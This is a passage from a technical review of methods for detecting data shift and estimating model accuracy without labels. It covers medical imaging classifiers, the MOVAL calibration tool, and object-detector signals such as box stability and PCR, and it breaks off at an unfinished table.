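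### Chest X-rays through the arrival of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a shift that was obvious to radiologists. They had much more data, with 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020. The classifier looks for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They measured its performance mainly by the AUC for distinguishing X-rays with a finding from those without it, averaged over the findings.

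They built three label-free detectors, all with an MMD test:

- one compares image features from an autoencoder;
- one compares the classifier's 14 output probabilities;
- one joins the features and the outputs into a single vector.

To study the pandemic, Kore and colleagues repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from an earlier one. The combined detector responded to the arrival of COVID-19 and to the end of the first wave, each time with a delay, but the AUC hardly changed. They show only the combined detector's results for this period, so it is unclear whether the shift was detectable from the images, the outputs or both.

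The evidence is too weak to call this shift harmless. The software that extracted the "true" findings from the radiologists' reports dates from 2019, before anyone had written a report about COVID-19. A stable AUC on the old findings doesn't show that the classifier handled the new disease well. Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can corrupt automatic labels and so hide a real loss.

The team compared the three detectors directly only in simulations, adding extra patients from one group to a set of 4,000 X-rays. Compared with the combined detector, the output-based one was nearly as sensitive and the image-based one was usually less sensitive. The AUC stayed fairly stable in most of these simulations. When the team added patients from one of the hospitals, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for individual findings changed more.

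Sensitivity varied a lot between patient groups, and Kore and colleagues could not establish why. The combined detector detected a shift when patients aged 18 to 35 made up an extra 5% of the set, but patients over 65 had to make up an extra 30%. Such uneven sensitivity makes the detector a poor measure of the size of a shift, regardless of how that size relates to accuracy.

The result also depended on sample size. With 500 X-rays per set, the p-value never fell below 0.1 as the team added men, but with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 once the extra men made up 40% of the set. The pandemic comparison also used 500 X-rays, so that shift was probably much larger than a change in the sex ratio. The p-values were not corrected for repeated testing, so a single low one would mean little. A small hospital may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

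Kore and colleagues still recommend monitoring the inputs, partly because a shift can make a hospital's accuracy checks misleading. In their example, with the totals corrected here, a hospital reviews 90 men and 10 women every month and finds 7 false alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% overall. If women come to make up 90% of the patients and the hospital keeps reviewing the old mix, it will keep reporting 9%, although the real rate will be about 19%. Input monitoring would detect the change in patients, so the hospital could update its sample.

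### Two hospitals with large shifts, one with a loss

The clearest example of a harmless shift comes from tissue slides. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested PathGen-CLIP, a network trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and texts. It classifies an image by choosing which of two descriptions, one of a tumour and one of normal tissue, matches the image better.

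The images came from Camelyon17, which covers five hospitals. Guan and Zhou used the 33,560 images from the three hospitals with the same scanner as the reference set. The other two hospitals each use another scanner. From each of these two, they drew 20 batches of 5,000 images, each half tumour and half normal, and computed four shift statistics. They divided each statistic by its typical value for batches from the reference hospitals, so a value of 25 means 25 times the ordinary variation.

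| Measure | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance | about 25 | about 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 | about 270 |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

All four statistics, including a classifier trained to tell old pictures from new, flagged both hospitals in every batch, but the network did much worse at only one of them. The Mahalanobis distance was twice as large at the other, the fifth hospital, where the AUC rose slightly. The pictures there had changed in ways that didn't confuse the classes, as with the upward move in the Gaussian example.

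The nearly perfect fit that Xie, Odonnat and colleagues found on the same collection apparently came from three test sets, and Guan and Zhou's result rests on only two shifts, one for each hospital. The 20 batches from each hospital are samples of the same pictures, so they show that the measurements are stable but don't count as additional shifts. Two hospitals are enough to show that a large distance can occur without a loss of accuracy, but too few to estimate how often a large distance does come with a loss.

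The confidence index pointed in the right direction at both hospitals. With $p_i$ for the predicted probability that picture $i$ shows a tumour, it is

$$\text{CDI} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - 0.5|.$$

The index is 0 if every prediction gives both classes a probability of 0.5, and 1 if every prediction is certain. With two classes, the highest class probability is always $0.5 + |p_i - 0.5|$, so the index equals twice the average confidence minus 1, although Guan and Zhou present it as a new indicator. A second version based on entropy gave similar results.

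At the fourth hospital, however, average confidence fell by only about 3 points, while AUC fell by a quarter. The unfitted difference of confidences treats the fall in confidence as the loss of accuracy, so an operator using it would suspect only a mild problem. Guan and Zhou suggest using distances as an early warning and confidence to judge whether the shift does harm. That seems sensible for these two hospitals, but half of every batch was tumour, so the test doesn't show how a different share of tumours could change confidence.

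### Changes that the outputs ignore

A distance on a network's own features can grow without any effect on its predictions, and Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built such a case exactly. They took two public chest X-ray classifiers. In each, the last layer turns 1,024 features $h$ into 18 outputs by

$$z = Wh + b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ a vector of constants. Any change $\delta$ with $W\delta = 0$ leaves all outputs as they were, because $W(h + \delta) + b = Wh + b$. In both classifiers, the changes with this property fill 1,013 of the 1,024 dimensions.

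The team shifted the features along such a direction by three amounts in each classifier. An MMD test on the features detected the shift in all six cases, but the same test on the outputs never did. The team then applied 30 artificial changes, such as blur and lower contrast, to the X-rays themselves. The feature test detected 97% of these changes, and the output test detected 52%.

The best predictor of harm depended on how harm was measured. One measure was a rise in the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true answers (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). The average movement of the output probabilities predicted this rise best, and neither of the two feature distances did better than always guessing the average harm. For losses in AUC and F1, however, the MMD on features ranked first. Both classifiers fell short of the AUC of 0.75 that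 the team had required beforehand, so these rankings may not hold for a classifier good enough to use. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that outputs always predict harm better than features.

### MOVAL calibrates confidence class by class

If an operator does rely on outputs, the confidences need correcting, and one correction for all classes may not be enough. Medical data often contain many examples of one class and few of another. Networks trained on such data tend to be too confident when they predict the common class and not confident enough when they predict a rare one. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, address this with a software tool called MOVAL. Its class-wise calibration works as follows:

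1. Run the model on labelled validation images from the original source and sort them by predicted class.
2. For each predicted class $j$, compute $\alpha_j$, the share of these predictions that are correct.
3. Adjust the confidences in each group until their average equals $\alpha_j$.
4. Keep the adjustments fixed and run the model on the new, unlabelled images. Adjust each confidence according to the predicted class, then average them all to estimate the accuracy.

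One way to do the third step is temperature scaling. The model's raw scores $z_i$ for image $i$ are divided by a number $T_j$ before the softmax function $\sigma$ turns them into probabilities. MOVAL looks for the $T_j$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,\hat{y}_i = j} \max_k\, \sigma(z_i/T_j)_k = \alpha_j,$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted class and $N_j$ the number of images in the group. A temperature above 1 makes the model less certain. With two classes whose raw scores differ by 2, for example, the confidence is 88% at a temperature of 1 and 73% at a temperature of 2. MOVAL also has class-wise versions of the difference of confidences, which subtracts a separate amount for each class, and of average thresholded confidence, which sets a separate threshold.

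For example, suppose that on validation images a skin classifier predicts "mole" 90% of the time, with 97% confidence and 95% accuracy, and "melanoma" 10% of the time, with 80% confidence and 60% accuracy. Overall, confidence exceeds accuracy by 3.8 points. A new clinic then sends more suspicious cases, and half of the predictions are now "melanoma". If confidence and accuracy within each group stay the same, subtracting 3.8 points from every confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 84.7%. Correcting each class separately, by 2 points for "mole" and 20 for "melanoma", gives 77.5%, which is the true accuracy.

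But accuracy within a predicted class can change when the class frequencies do. The earlier classifier, which gets 95% of cars and 85% of trucks right, is correct in 86.4% of its "car" predictions when there are equal numbers of each, and in 98.3% when there are nine cars for every truck. Its overall accuracy on the nine-to-one mix is 94%, but the class-wise estimate would be 87.4% if the calibrated confidences stayed at their old averages. Class-wise calibration only partly solved the problem in Li and colleagues' own stress test, in which they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with very unequal classes and tested it on the two rarest classes alone. It reduced the average error of the estimates from 27.0 points to 21.7.

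For segmentation, MOVAL treats every pixel as a small classification and estimates F1, because accuracy is close to 100% whenever most of the picture is background. It uses the calibrated probabilities in place of the missing labels:

$$\hat{F}_1 = \frac{2\sum_{i \in P} \hat{p}_i}{|P| + \sum_i \hat{p}_i}.$$

Here $P$ is the set of pixels that the model marks as lesion, and $\hat{p}_i$ is the calibrated probability that pixel $i$ belongs to a lesion. If the model marks 100 pixels whose probabilities average 0.8, and the probabilities of all the other pixels add up to 40, the expected number of correctly marked pixels is 80 and the expected lesion size is $80 + 40 = 120$ pixels. The estimate is therefore $160/220$, or 73%.

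### MOVAL's errors on medical images

The final version of MOVAL averages three calibrated estimates, a different three for each task and measure. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, for accuracy on skin lesions and F1 on the three kinds of magnetic resonance (MR) scan. All the real test sets come from institutions or scanners different from those of the training images.

| Task | Average confidence, uncorrected | Thresholded confidence, one threshold | MOVAL | MOVAL, artificial shifts |
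|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 7 datasets | 20.8 | 8.3 | 3.9 | – |
| Heart, 4 sites | 15.9 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Prostate, 5 datasets | 18.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Brain lesions, 12 scanners | 51.8 | 40.5 | 25.5 | 2.1 |

In the first three rows, estimates from uncorrected confidence were off by 16 to 21 points. MOVAL reduced the error to below 4 points without any labels from the new sites. It also needs few labels from the original site. Li and colleagues suggest about 60 images per class for classification and about six volumes for 3D segmentation.

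The skin result looks worse by a stricter measure. Accuracy depends mostly on common moles, which make up two thirds of the original collection and 99% of one of the new ones. When Li and colleagues estimated recall for each kind of lesion and averaged the errors, MOVAL was off by 23.0 points, and for F1 it was off by 23.2. An accuracy estimate within 4 points is therefore little help to a clinic that wants to know how many melanomas the classifier misses.

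The estimates clearly failed on brain lesions. The model was trained on scans of 88 patients from one scanner and tested on scans of 565 patients from 12 others. The estimates were off by 25.5 points on average, making them too inaccurate to use in deciding whether a hospital should adopt the model. The simulated tests did not reveal this problem, since the error across 83 simulated changes to the same kind of scan was only 2.1 points.

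Disagreement between estimates based on different confidence scores might have given a warning. MOVAL can replace the highest class probability with other scores, including energy, which it computes from the model's raw scores for all classes. With one of the class-wise methods, estimates based on energy had an average error of 16.8 points on the 12 scanners, compared with 28.8 for the other scores, so the estimates must have differed by at least 12 points on average. Li and colleagues recommend treating such disagreement as a sign of a severe shift and having people check the results.

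These experiments compare MOVAL only with other confidence-based methods, so they don't show that a distance would have done worse. Li and colleagues accept that distances can be good indicators, but object on practical grounds that such methods need the old validation data at every estimate, a separately fitted regression, or both. MOVAL stores a few numbers per class and produces an estimate directly in percentage points.

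The method assumes that predictions with a given calibrated confidence are correct equally often at the new site and the old one. Li and colleagues expect this to hold best when only the scanner or the imaging protocol changes, and less well when the patients or the labelling rules change too. The brain scans show that the assumption can fail even with a change of scanner. For severe shifts, Li and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample of the new images and recalibrating if necessary.

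## Vehicle and pedestrian detectors on unlabelled datasets

The accuracy of object detectors is harder to estimate without labels than that of classifiers or segmentation networks, because the number of objects a detector predicts varies from image to image. A classifier makes one decision per image, and a segmentation network makes one per pixel.

### Small objects, loose boxes and missing boxes

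Global image features mostly describe the background. In a 1,920 × 1,080 street image, a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall covers 0.2% of the area. A new city can change the road, buildings and sky a great deal without making pedestrians harder to find. A slight blur can hide distant pedestrians while hardly changing the average features. This supports Deng and Zheng's doubts about using whole-image statistics for detectors. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) also finds that global distances tend to average away the differences that affect mAP, although it compares image sets for training detectors, not for testing them.

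A detector can also lose accuracy while recognising every object. If the pedestrian's box shifts 10 pixels sideways, its IoU with the true box is 30/50, or 0.6. The box still counts as correct at a threshold of 0.50 but fails at seven of the ten thresholds in the strict mAP. The detector may be just as confident that the box contains a person.

Missed objects are a problem for confidence-based signals, because a missed object has no box and therefore no confidence. Suppose a detector finds five nearby pedestrians with a confidence of 0.9 and five distant ones with 0.5. If fog hides the distant ones and leaves the others unchanged, average confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.9 while the detector misses half the people. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that changes the surroundings of objects, calls this kind of failure suppression, in which the detector misses more objects and produces fewer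 boxes, with about as many false boxes as before. It distinguishes suppression from confusion, in which missed objects and false boxes both increase. The two failures can lower mAP equally, but confusion increases the number of boxes.

### The box stability score

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, propose a signal based on the positions of the boxes. They expect a detector's boxes to stay in place under a small disturbance when the detector is accurate, and to move when it is struggling. The score takes four steps:

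1. Run the detector on a picture as usual.
2. Run it again with dropout, which sets some of its internal features to zero at random.
3. Match the boxes from the two runs so that the matched pairs overlap as well as possible overall.
4. Average the overlap of the matched pairs in each picture, then average over all pictures.

With $b_j$ and $\hat b_j$ for the two boxes in pair $j$, and $N$ for the number of pairs, the score for one picture is

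$$\text{BoS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{IoU}(b_j, \hat b_j).$$

The description above simplifies the paper's formula, which averages a loss equal to one minus a variant of IoU. The variant also accounts for how far apart two boxes are when they don't overlap. The loss falls as the boxes become more stable, but a line fits equally well whether the measure rises or falls with stability.

For example, suppose a detector draws three boxes of 10 by 10 units around three cars, and dropout shifts two of them sideways:

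| Car | Shift | Shared area | Combined area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 90 | 110 | 0.82 |
| C | 5 | 50 | 150 | 0.33 |

The stability score is the average, 0.72. If dropout removes the box around car C instead of shifting it, the score rises to 0.91, because the matching includes only as many pairs as the smaller set has boxes, so the average covers only A and B. A car that the detector misses in both runs doesn't affect the score. Box stability measures how consistently the detector places the boxes it draws, so it can reflect missed objects only if they become more common in the same images where the remaining boxes become unstable.

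That seems to happen often enough, at least for one detector. Yang and colleagues did most of their tests on RetinaNet, a widely used detector, with a ResNet-50 as its backbone (the part that extracts features). They trained it on COCO to find vehicles and collected ten labelled datasets that contain vehicles, including COCO itself, Cityscapes, KITTI, BDD, the traffic-camera collection DETRAC and the low-light collection ExDark. They sampled 250 images from each dataset and made 50 altered versions of each sample, applying three random transformations to each version, such as sharpening, rotation or colour-temperature changes. This is Deng and Zheng's meta-set method without the new backgrounds. Across these sets, box stability and mAP had an $R^2$ above 0.94 and a Spearman correlation above 0.93.

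Both figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the 500 sets come from only ten sources and the team chose the dropout rate and the layers it applies to by maximising $R^2$ on the sets used for fitting. Other detectors gave weaker results. Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, had an $R^2$ of 0.83 and a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with a Swin transformer backbone. Yang and colleagues call the correlation somewhat weak for two further combinations of detector and backbone.

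They also found that the correlation may not hold when mAP is very low, because the detector then misses so many objects that too few boxes remain to compare. They suggest using the score only where mAP is above roughly 15%, but an operator can't check this without labels. The score must be computed over a set of images, preferably more than 50. For single boxes, stability predicted overlap with the true box better than confidence did ($R^2$ of 0.72 against 0.49), but Yang and colleagues still consider this relation weak.

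### A direct test of the Fréchet distance

In their comparison of methods, Yang and colleagues also directly tested the Fréchet distance on a fixed detector. They computed the distance between the training images and each new set using features from the last stage of the detector's own backbone, which makes it a model-feature statistic. They also adapted four output-based signals: average confidence, average thresholded confidence (ATC), and two scores that count a box as correct if its confidence is high or its entropy is low, respectively.

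For each method, Yang and colleagues fitted a line on the altered sets from all datasets but one, then used it to estimate mAP on the original pictures of the remaining dataset. They repeated this for every dataset, and did the same for pedestrians with a detector trained on CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded scenes. In a third test, they estimated the accuracy for each class on five datasets that contain both classes. The errors below are in percentage points of mAP. Yang and colleagues call them RMSE, but they are averages of the errors on the individual datasets, like mean absolute errors. The first row, calculated here from the true scores, shows the error from guessing the mean mAP of the other datasets, which requires no labels beyond those used to fit the lines.

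| Method | Vehicles, 10 datasets | Pedestrians, 9 datasets | Both classes, 5 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the mean | 5.0 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Fréchet distance | 7.02 | 3.76 | 5.23 |
| Share of confident boxes | 5.26 | 4.04 | 4.69 |
| Share of low-entropy boxes | 5.52 | 3.42 | 4.67 |
| Average confidence | 7.60 | 4.13 | 5.13 |
| ATC | 4.46 | 4.13 | 5.13 |
| Box stability | 2.25 | 3.29 | 4.29 |

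For vehicles, estimates based on the Fréchet distance were on average 2 points further off than guessing the mean. They had an $R^2$ of −1.5, while the stability-based estimates had 0.77, noticeably below the 0.94 on the altered sets. The distance did no better with other detectors. Its error ranged from 7.02 to 8.70 points across four combinations of detector and backbone, and it was the worst method in three of them.

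The Fréchet distance did much better for pedestrians. Its average error was only half a point above that of box stability, and its errors were more even, the largest being 5.2 points compared with 6.4. Squaring the errors before averaging, as RMSE normally requires, puts the distance slightly ahead, at 3.8 points compared with 4.0 for box stability. Yang and colleagues don't comment on this, but the distance was competitive with their own method in one of their two main tests.

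The difference is probably due to how difficult each detector's training source is. The pedestrian detector was most accurate on CrowdHuman, the source of its training pictures, so its accuracy could fall as distance grew. The vehicle detector scored 34.2% on COCO, its own source, but 40.2% on Cityscapes, 41.1% on DETRAC and 41.2% on KITTI. The distance-based estimates were furthest off on these four datasets, by 9 to 15 points. A line that gives lower accuracy at larger distances can't fit a detector that does better on other datasets than on its own source. This remains a conjecture, because the published errors don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low and the distances aren't listed, but it closely resembles what happened with Caltech in Deng and Zheng's experiment.

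The two-class test shows the same problem within a single set of images. From COCO to KITTI, the detector's score for people fell from 43.1% to 11.9%, while its score for cars rose from 34.0% to 43.7%. The Fréchet distance between the two datasets is a single number, so it can't predict both changes without a separate conversion from distance to score for each class. Even with separate conversions, the prediction for KITTI cars was off by 13.6 points. Box stability, which measures the detector's response, did little better, with an error of 12.5 points. Averaged over the five datasets, the error from the distance was slightly lower than that from box stability for cars (4.8 points against 5.4) but clearly higher for people (5.7 against 3.2).

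Adding the Fréchet distance to box stability as a second input made the vehicle estimates worse. The distance therefore seems to add little to a linear fit that already includes the stability score, though with only ten sources the extra input could also have caused overfitting.

### Candidate boxes before duplicates are removed

A detector usually produces many overlapping candidate boxes for each object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the most confident candidate and deletes those that overlap it heavily. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) uses these deleted candidates to estimate mAP. The method, called PCR, doesn't need a second run with dropout.

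*Consistency* compares each final box with a merged version of the candidates it replaced, using their IoU and the closeness of their centres. A sigmoid function gives more weight to final boxes with low confidence. With the usual sigmoid formula and the settings in the paper's supplement, the weight is 0.88 for a box with a confidence of 0.2 and 0.02 for one with a confidence of 0.8. The resulting score is negatively correlated with mAP, possibly because the weighting gives a set with many uncertain boxes a higher score even if its candidates agree no better. When consistency was used alone, removing the weights raised the estimation error from 6.64 to 8.24 points.

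*Reliability* uses the confidences of the candidates that overlap a final box. If many candidates around a car are confident, the car is probably real and the box probably well placed. This score gives more weight to confident candidates but keeps a minimum weight for the others, and it rises with mAP. A line combines the two scores, averaged over the pictures:

$$\widehat{\text{mAP}} = w_0 + w_1 \bar S^{C} + w_2 \bar S^{R}.$$

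The PCR team also proposed a different meta-set. They argue that the transformations in Yang and colleagues' sets look artificial and produce too narrow a range of accuracies, mostly around 25% to 35% mAP, so they used ten of the ImageNet-C corruptions at all five severities instead. They left out corruptions that would move the objects, such as zoom blur, because the original bounding boxes would no longer be correct. Accuracy on the new sets ranges from nearly 0% to 40% mAP.

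The table gives the errors for both meta-sets, averaged over RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN with two backbones each. The test sets are the original, uncorrupted datasets in every case, and the first row again comes from guessing the mean of the other datasets:

| Method | Vehicles, transformed | Vehicles, corrupted | Pedestrians, transformed | Pedestrians, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the mean | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
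| Share of confident boxes | 5.9 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| Share of low-entropy boxes | 6.1 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| ATC | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Box stability | 4.9 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| PCR | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

PCR had the lowest average error in all four columns. But every method did worse with the corruption-based meta-set, which the team considers more realistic, and for vehicles even PCR then had a slightly larger error than guessing the mean. The test sets aren't pictures of bad weather, though corruptions may well resemble bad weather more than random colour changes do. Their true vehicle scores lie between 25% and 44%, and a line fitted partly to dozens of badly degraded sets can easily be inaccurate at the upper end. When the team left out the sets with mAP below 5%, PCR's error fell from 5.7 to 5.2 points, the same as guessing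 the mean.

The errors by dataset fit this explanation. With the corrupted sets, PCR's vehicle estimates were off by an average of 11.6 points on KITTI, 9.9 on COCO, 9.3 on Cityscapes and 7.3 on DETRAC, the four datasets with the highest scores. They were off by about 2 points on Udacity and Traffic, two of the datasets with the lowest scores. For pedestrians, KITTI was the easiest dataset, with an error of 0.8 points, and EuroCity was the hardest, with 8.7. Whether a dataset is easy or hard to estimate therefore depends on the type of object being detected.

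The classification signals sometimes failed completely. With one RetinaNet, ATC missed the true score of 39.9% on DETRAC by 62 points, so its estimate was either below 0% or above 100%. No method did well on very difficult pictures with a single fitted line. On the hardest tenth of the vehicle pictures, PCR was off by 13.1 points and box stability by 13.9. Fitting a separate line on sets with mAP below 5% reduced these errors to 5.6 and 6.7 points, but to choose that line, the operator must already know that accuracy has collapsed, which is what the estimate is meant to show.

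The comparison between PCR and box stability is less clear than it looks in the table, for two reasons. First, the PCR team could not reproduce some of Yang and colleagues' results directly from the released code, so they modified it. Their version of box stability had an average error of 4.9 points on vehicles with the transformed sets, compared with 3.9 in the original paper for the same four types of detector. Second, they seem to have tuned PCR's settings on the same kind of held-out errors that they report, whereas Yang and colleagues tuned theirs on the fitting sets. But PCR beat box stability at every setting they tried in that tuning experiment, so its advantage there doesn't depend on a lucky choice of setting.

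PCR's advantage over box stability almost disappears with several classes. For detectors trained on COCO and tested on five datasets, PCR had an average error of 7.75 points and box stability 7.96. PCR was better with both ResNet-50 backbones, and box stability was better with both Swin backbones. On the corrupted vehicle sets, combining the two methods gave an error of 5.15 points, lower than either alone. Agreement among candidates and stability under dropout evidently contain somewhat different information.

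Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, change the picture instead of the network. They run the detector on several altered views of the same picture and measure how well the boxes agree. They report more than 90% congruence with F1 and two other detection scores on Open Images and KITTI. This supports using their score to compare detectors, but congruence isn't an error in points of mAP, so the result can't go in the tables above.

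A detector's design also affects how strongly its outputs respond to a shift. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested recent detectors on drawings, tattoos and other unusual pictures of COCO's objects. The entropy of YOLOv8x and RT-DETR rose only slightly as mAP fell, even though RT-DETR lost about 69% of its mAP on tattoos. Because such small differences in entropy correspond to large losses in mAP, a little noise in the entropy could ruin an estimate of mAP based on it.

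### Distances that ignore the detector

All the methods in these comparisons, including the Fréchet distance, use the detector under test. Few studies in this literature use strictly input-only statistics, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), to predict a fixed detector's accuracy. The PCR experiments don't include any Fréchet distance.

*Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) comes closest to testing this. Lambertenghi and Stocco took 1,064 pairs of images from KITTI and a virtual copy of it, and used two image generators, pix2pix and CycleGAN, to make the virtual images look more real. Thirteen existing measures of image quality did not consistently match the behaviour of a vehicle detector and a lane-keeping system on the resulting images. A measure that they fine-tuned for each task, using the content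 of the scene, correlated better with that behaviour.

This is a reason not to rely on generic distances, but it is weak evidence about FID in particular. Ten of the 13 measures compare a generated picture with its real counterpart, and only FID and a related distance based on MMD compare two whole sets. The experiment also used only two generators, which leaves very few sets for correlating such a distance with accuracy.

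Other detection papers report distances for different purposes. *Adversarially Trained Object Detector for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Fujii, Kera and Kawamoto, 2021) uses a Fréchet distance on the features of the detector YOLOv3 to decide how to train it. Training on adversarially altered photographs raised mAP on artworks by up to 7.7% but lowered it for small shifts such as a change of weather, and the distance helped to distinguish the two cases. It was therefore used to predict whether a training method would help, rather than how much accuracy an existing detector would lose. *COCO-O* (2023), which introduced the collection of drawings and tattoos, reports an FID of 132 and a 55.7% relative drop in mAP for a Faster R-CNN, but a single pair of numbers can't show a correlation.

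A proper test could use Yang and colleagues' ten vehicle datasets and nine pedestrian datasets, which are already labelled. It would require computing FID for every dataset and repeating the same leave-one-out fits.

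## COCO detectors on degraded images and on drawings

Comparing driving datasets mixes changes in the picture with changes in the objects, since cars in KITTI differ from cars in COCO in size and position as well as lighting. Degrading one set of photographs avoids this, because every object stays where it was. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) applied 17 degradations to COCO photographs and measured how well the small detector YOLOv10-Nano found people in them.

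Besides mAP, Becker and colleagues measured recall, precision and false alarms per image at every confidence threshold. They did this because an operator runs a detector at one threshold and needs to know how many people it finds there and how many false alarms it raises. They call the resulting curves together the detector's operating behaviour, and they estimate them from a single unlabelled image.

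### Measuring the faults in advance

The method does most of its work before the camera goes into use:

1. Becker and colleagues applied each degradation to labelled photographs at the three highest of the usual five severities. With the clean original, this gave 52 versions of every photograph.
2. They ran the unchanged detector on all versions and computed one set of curves for each of 18 conditions, namely clean pictures and the 17 types of degradation with their three severities pooled.
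3. They trained a small network, the monitor, to produce these curves from the detector's internal features for one picture. Every foggy picture had the same target, the curves for fog.
4. In use, the monitor reads the features of one new picture and returns estimated curves.

The monitor never receives or predicts the name of a condition. If $z(x)$ stands for the features of picture $x$ and $\mathcal{B}_w(\tau)$ for the behaviour under condition $w$ at threshold $\tau$, the best estimate under squared error is

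$$\hat{\mathcal{B}}(x;\tau) = \sum_w p(w \mid z(x))\,\mathcal{B}_w(\tau).$$

For example, if the features indicate a 70% chance of a fault that gives the detector 30% recall and a 30% chance of one that gives it 50% recall, the best estimate of recall is 36%. Confusing two faults adds little error to the estimate if they affect the detector in the same way.

On 1,650 new photographs, each in all 52 versions, the monitor's estimated precision-recall curves were off by an average of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always predicting the average curve gave an error of 0.128. Pooling the estimates from 32 pictures of the same condition lowered the monitor's error only to 0.044, so most of the error comes from estimates that are consistently wrong for certain conditions. For contrast changes, motion blur, snow and speckle noise, the average curve was more accurate than the monitor's estimates.

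The detector's confidences were much less informative than its features. Becker and colleagues trained another monitor on 41 summary numbers, such as the ten highest confidences and the number of boxes. Its error averaged 0.109 over three kinds of curve, compared with 0.044 for the monitor that used features and 0.121 for the average curves. They tested only this summary of the confidences, so a better one may exist.

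The estimates are still too rough to use as guarantees. When Becker and colleagues chose thresholds that should have kept false alarms below one per ten images, the detector exceeded this limit in an average of 10 of the 18 conditions. A safety margin fitted on labelled validation images removed the violations but reduced recall somewhat. Choosing a threshold for each image recovers little of the lost accuracy. Average F1 across the conditions rose from 64.1% to 66.0%, compared with 66.2% using the best possible threshold for each condition and 86.2% on clean images.

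### Similar faults, different losses

For 15 of the 17 degradations, the distance between the detector's accuracy curve and its normal curve grew as severity increased. Measuring this distance requires labels, so the result shows that stronger degradation changes the detector's performance more, but not that a distance between images would have predicted the change.

The type of degradation mattered a great deal, and its family was a poor guide. The table gives F1 at the threshold that suits clean pictures, and then at the best threshold for each condition:

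| Condition | Family | F1, clean threshold | F1, best threshold | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 86.2% | 86.3% | 0.27 |
| Fog | Weather | 81.0% | 81.1% | 0.28 |
| Snow | Weather | 66.4% | 67.5% | 0.18 |
| Speckle noise | Noise | 67.4% | 68.8% | 0.18 |
| Gaussian noise | Noise | 44.1% | 48.6% | 0.11 |
| JPEG compression | Digital | 51.6% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
| Glass blur | Blur | 51.8% | 58.6% | 0.08 |

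How similar two kinds of degradation look does not reliably show whether they affect a detector similarly. Fog lowered F1 by 5 points and snow by 20, although both are weather effects. Speckle noise and Gaussian noise both make a picture grainy, but F1 was 23 points lower with Gaussian noise than with speckle noise. Snow and speckle noise look nothing alike, yet their F1 scores differ by about a point and the best threshold is the same for both.

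JPEG compression and glass blur do equal harm at the clean threshold, but lowering the threshold recovers 7 points under glass blur and only 2 under compression. Under glass blur, the detector apparently still finds many people but gives them low confidence. Across all conditions, changes in recall and false alarms had a correlation of only 0.52, so no single number per image set, such as a Fréchet distance, can track both closely.

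Becker and colleagues tested the families more formally by using family membership to predict whether two conditions would affect the detector similarly. The AUC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing. In 5 of 84 pairs of conditions from different families, the two conditions had approximately the same effect. That count depends heavily on how one compares the curves, and another reasonable measure gave zero.

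The benchmark's design partly explains the weak result for families. Severity levels aren't comparable across fault types, so two similar faults can differ in harm because one is milder. A measured distance between the images would reflect how strong each fault is, which a family label doesn't, but Becker and colleagues didn't compare such a distance with the detector's behaviour.

One of their side experiments comes closer to testing whether similar features mean similar harm. They trained a classifier to identify the degradation from the detector's features and counted its mistakes, assuming that it would confuse conditions with similar features. It was right for 76% of images. If similar features meant similar harm, it should mostly confuse conditions that affect the detector in the same way. But the rank correlation between confusion and behaviour distance was only −0.11, and the most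 frequent confusion was also the nearest condition in behaviour for only 3 of the 18 conditions. Even conditions that are similar in the detector's own features therefore often differ in the harm they do.

The monitor avoids this problem because it is trained on measured harm to detection. For every pair of conditions, Becker and colleagues compared the distance between the predicted curves with the distance between the true ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 over the 18 conditions and 0.75 over all 52 combinations of type and severity. The lower figure is unsurprising, because the monitor's training target was the same for a picture at severity 3 as for one at severity 5. Both figures measure how well the monitor recognises, in new photographs, the kinds of fault it was trained on.

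### Faults that were missing from the training

An unfamiliar fault is a harder test. Becker and colleagues removed one degradation at a time from the monitor's training and then tested the monitor on it. The errors are for precision-recall curves:

| Removed degradation | Monitor without it | Monitor trained on it | Average curve |
|---|---|---|---|
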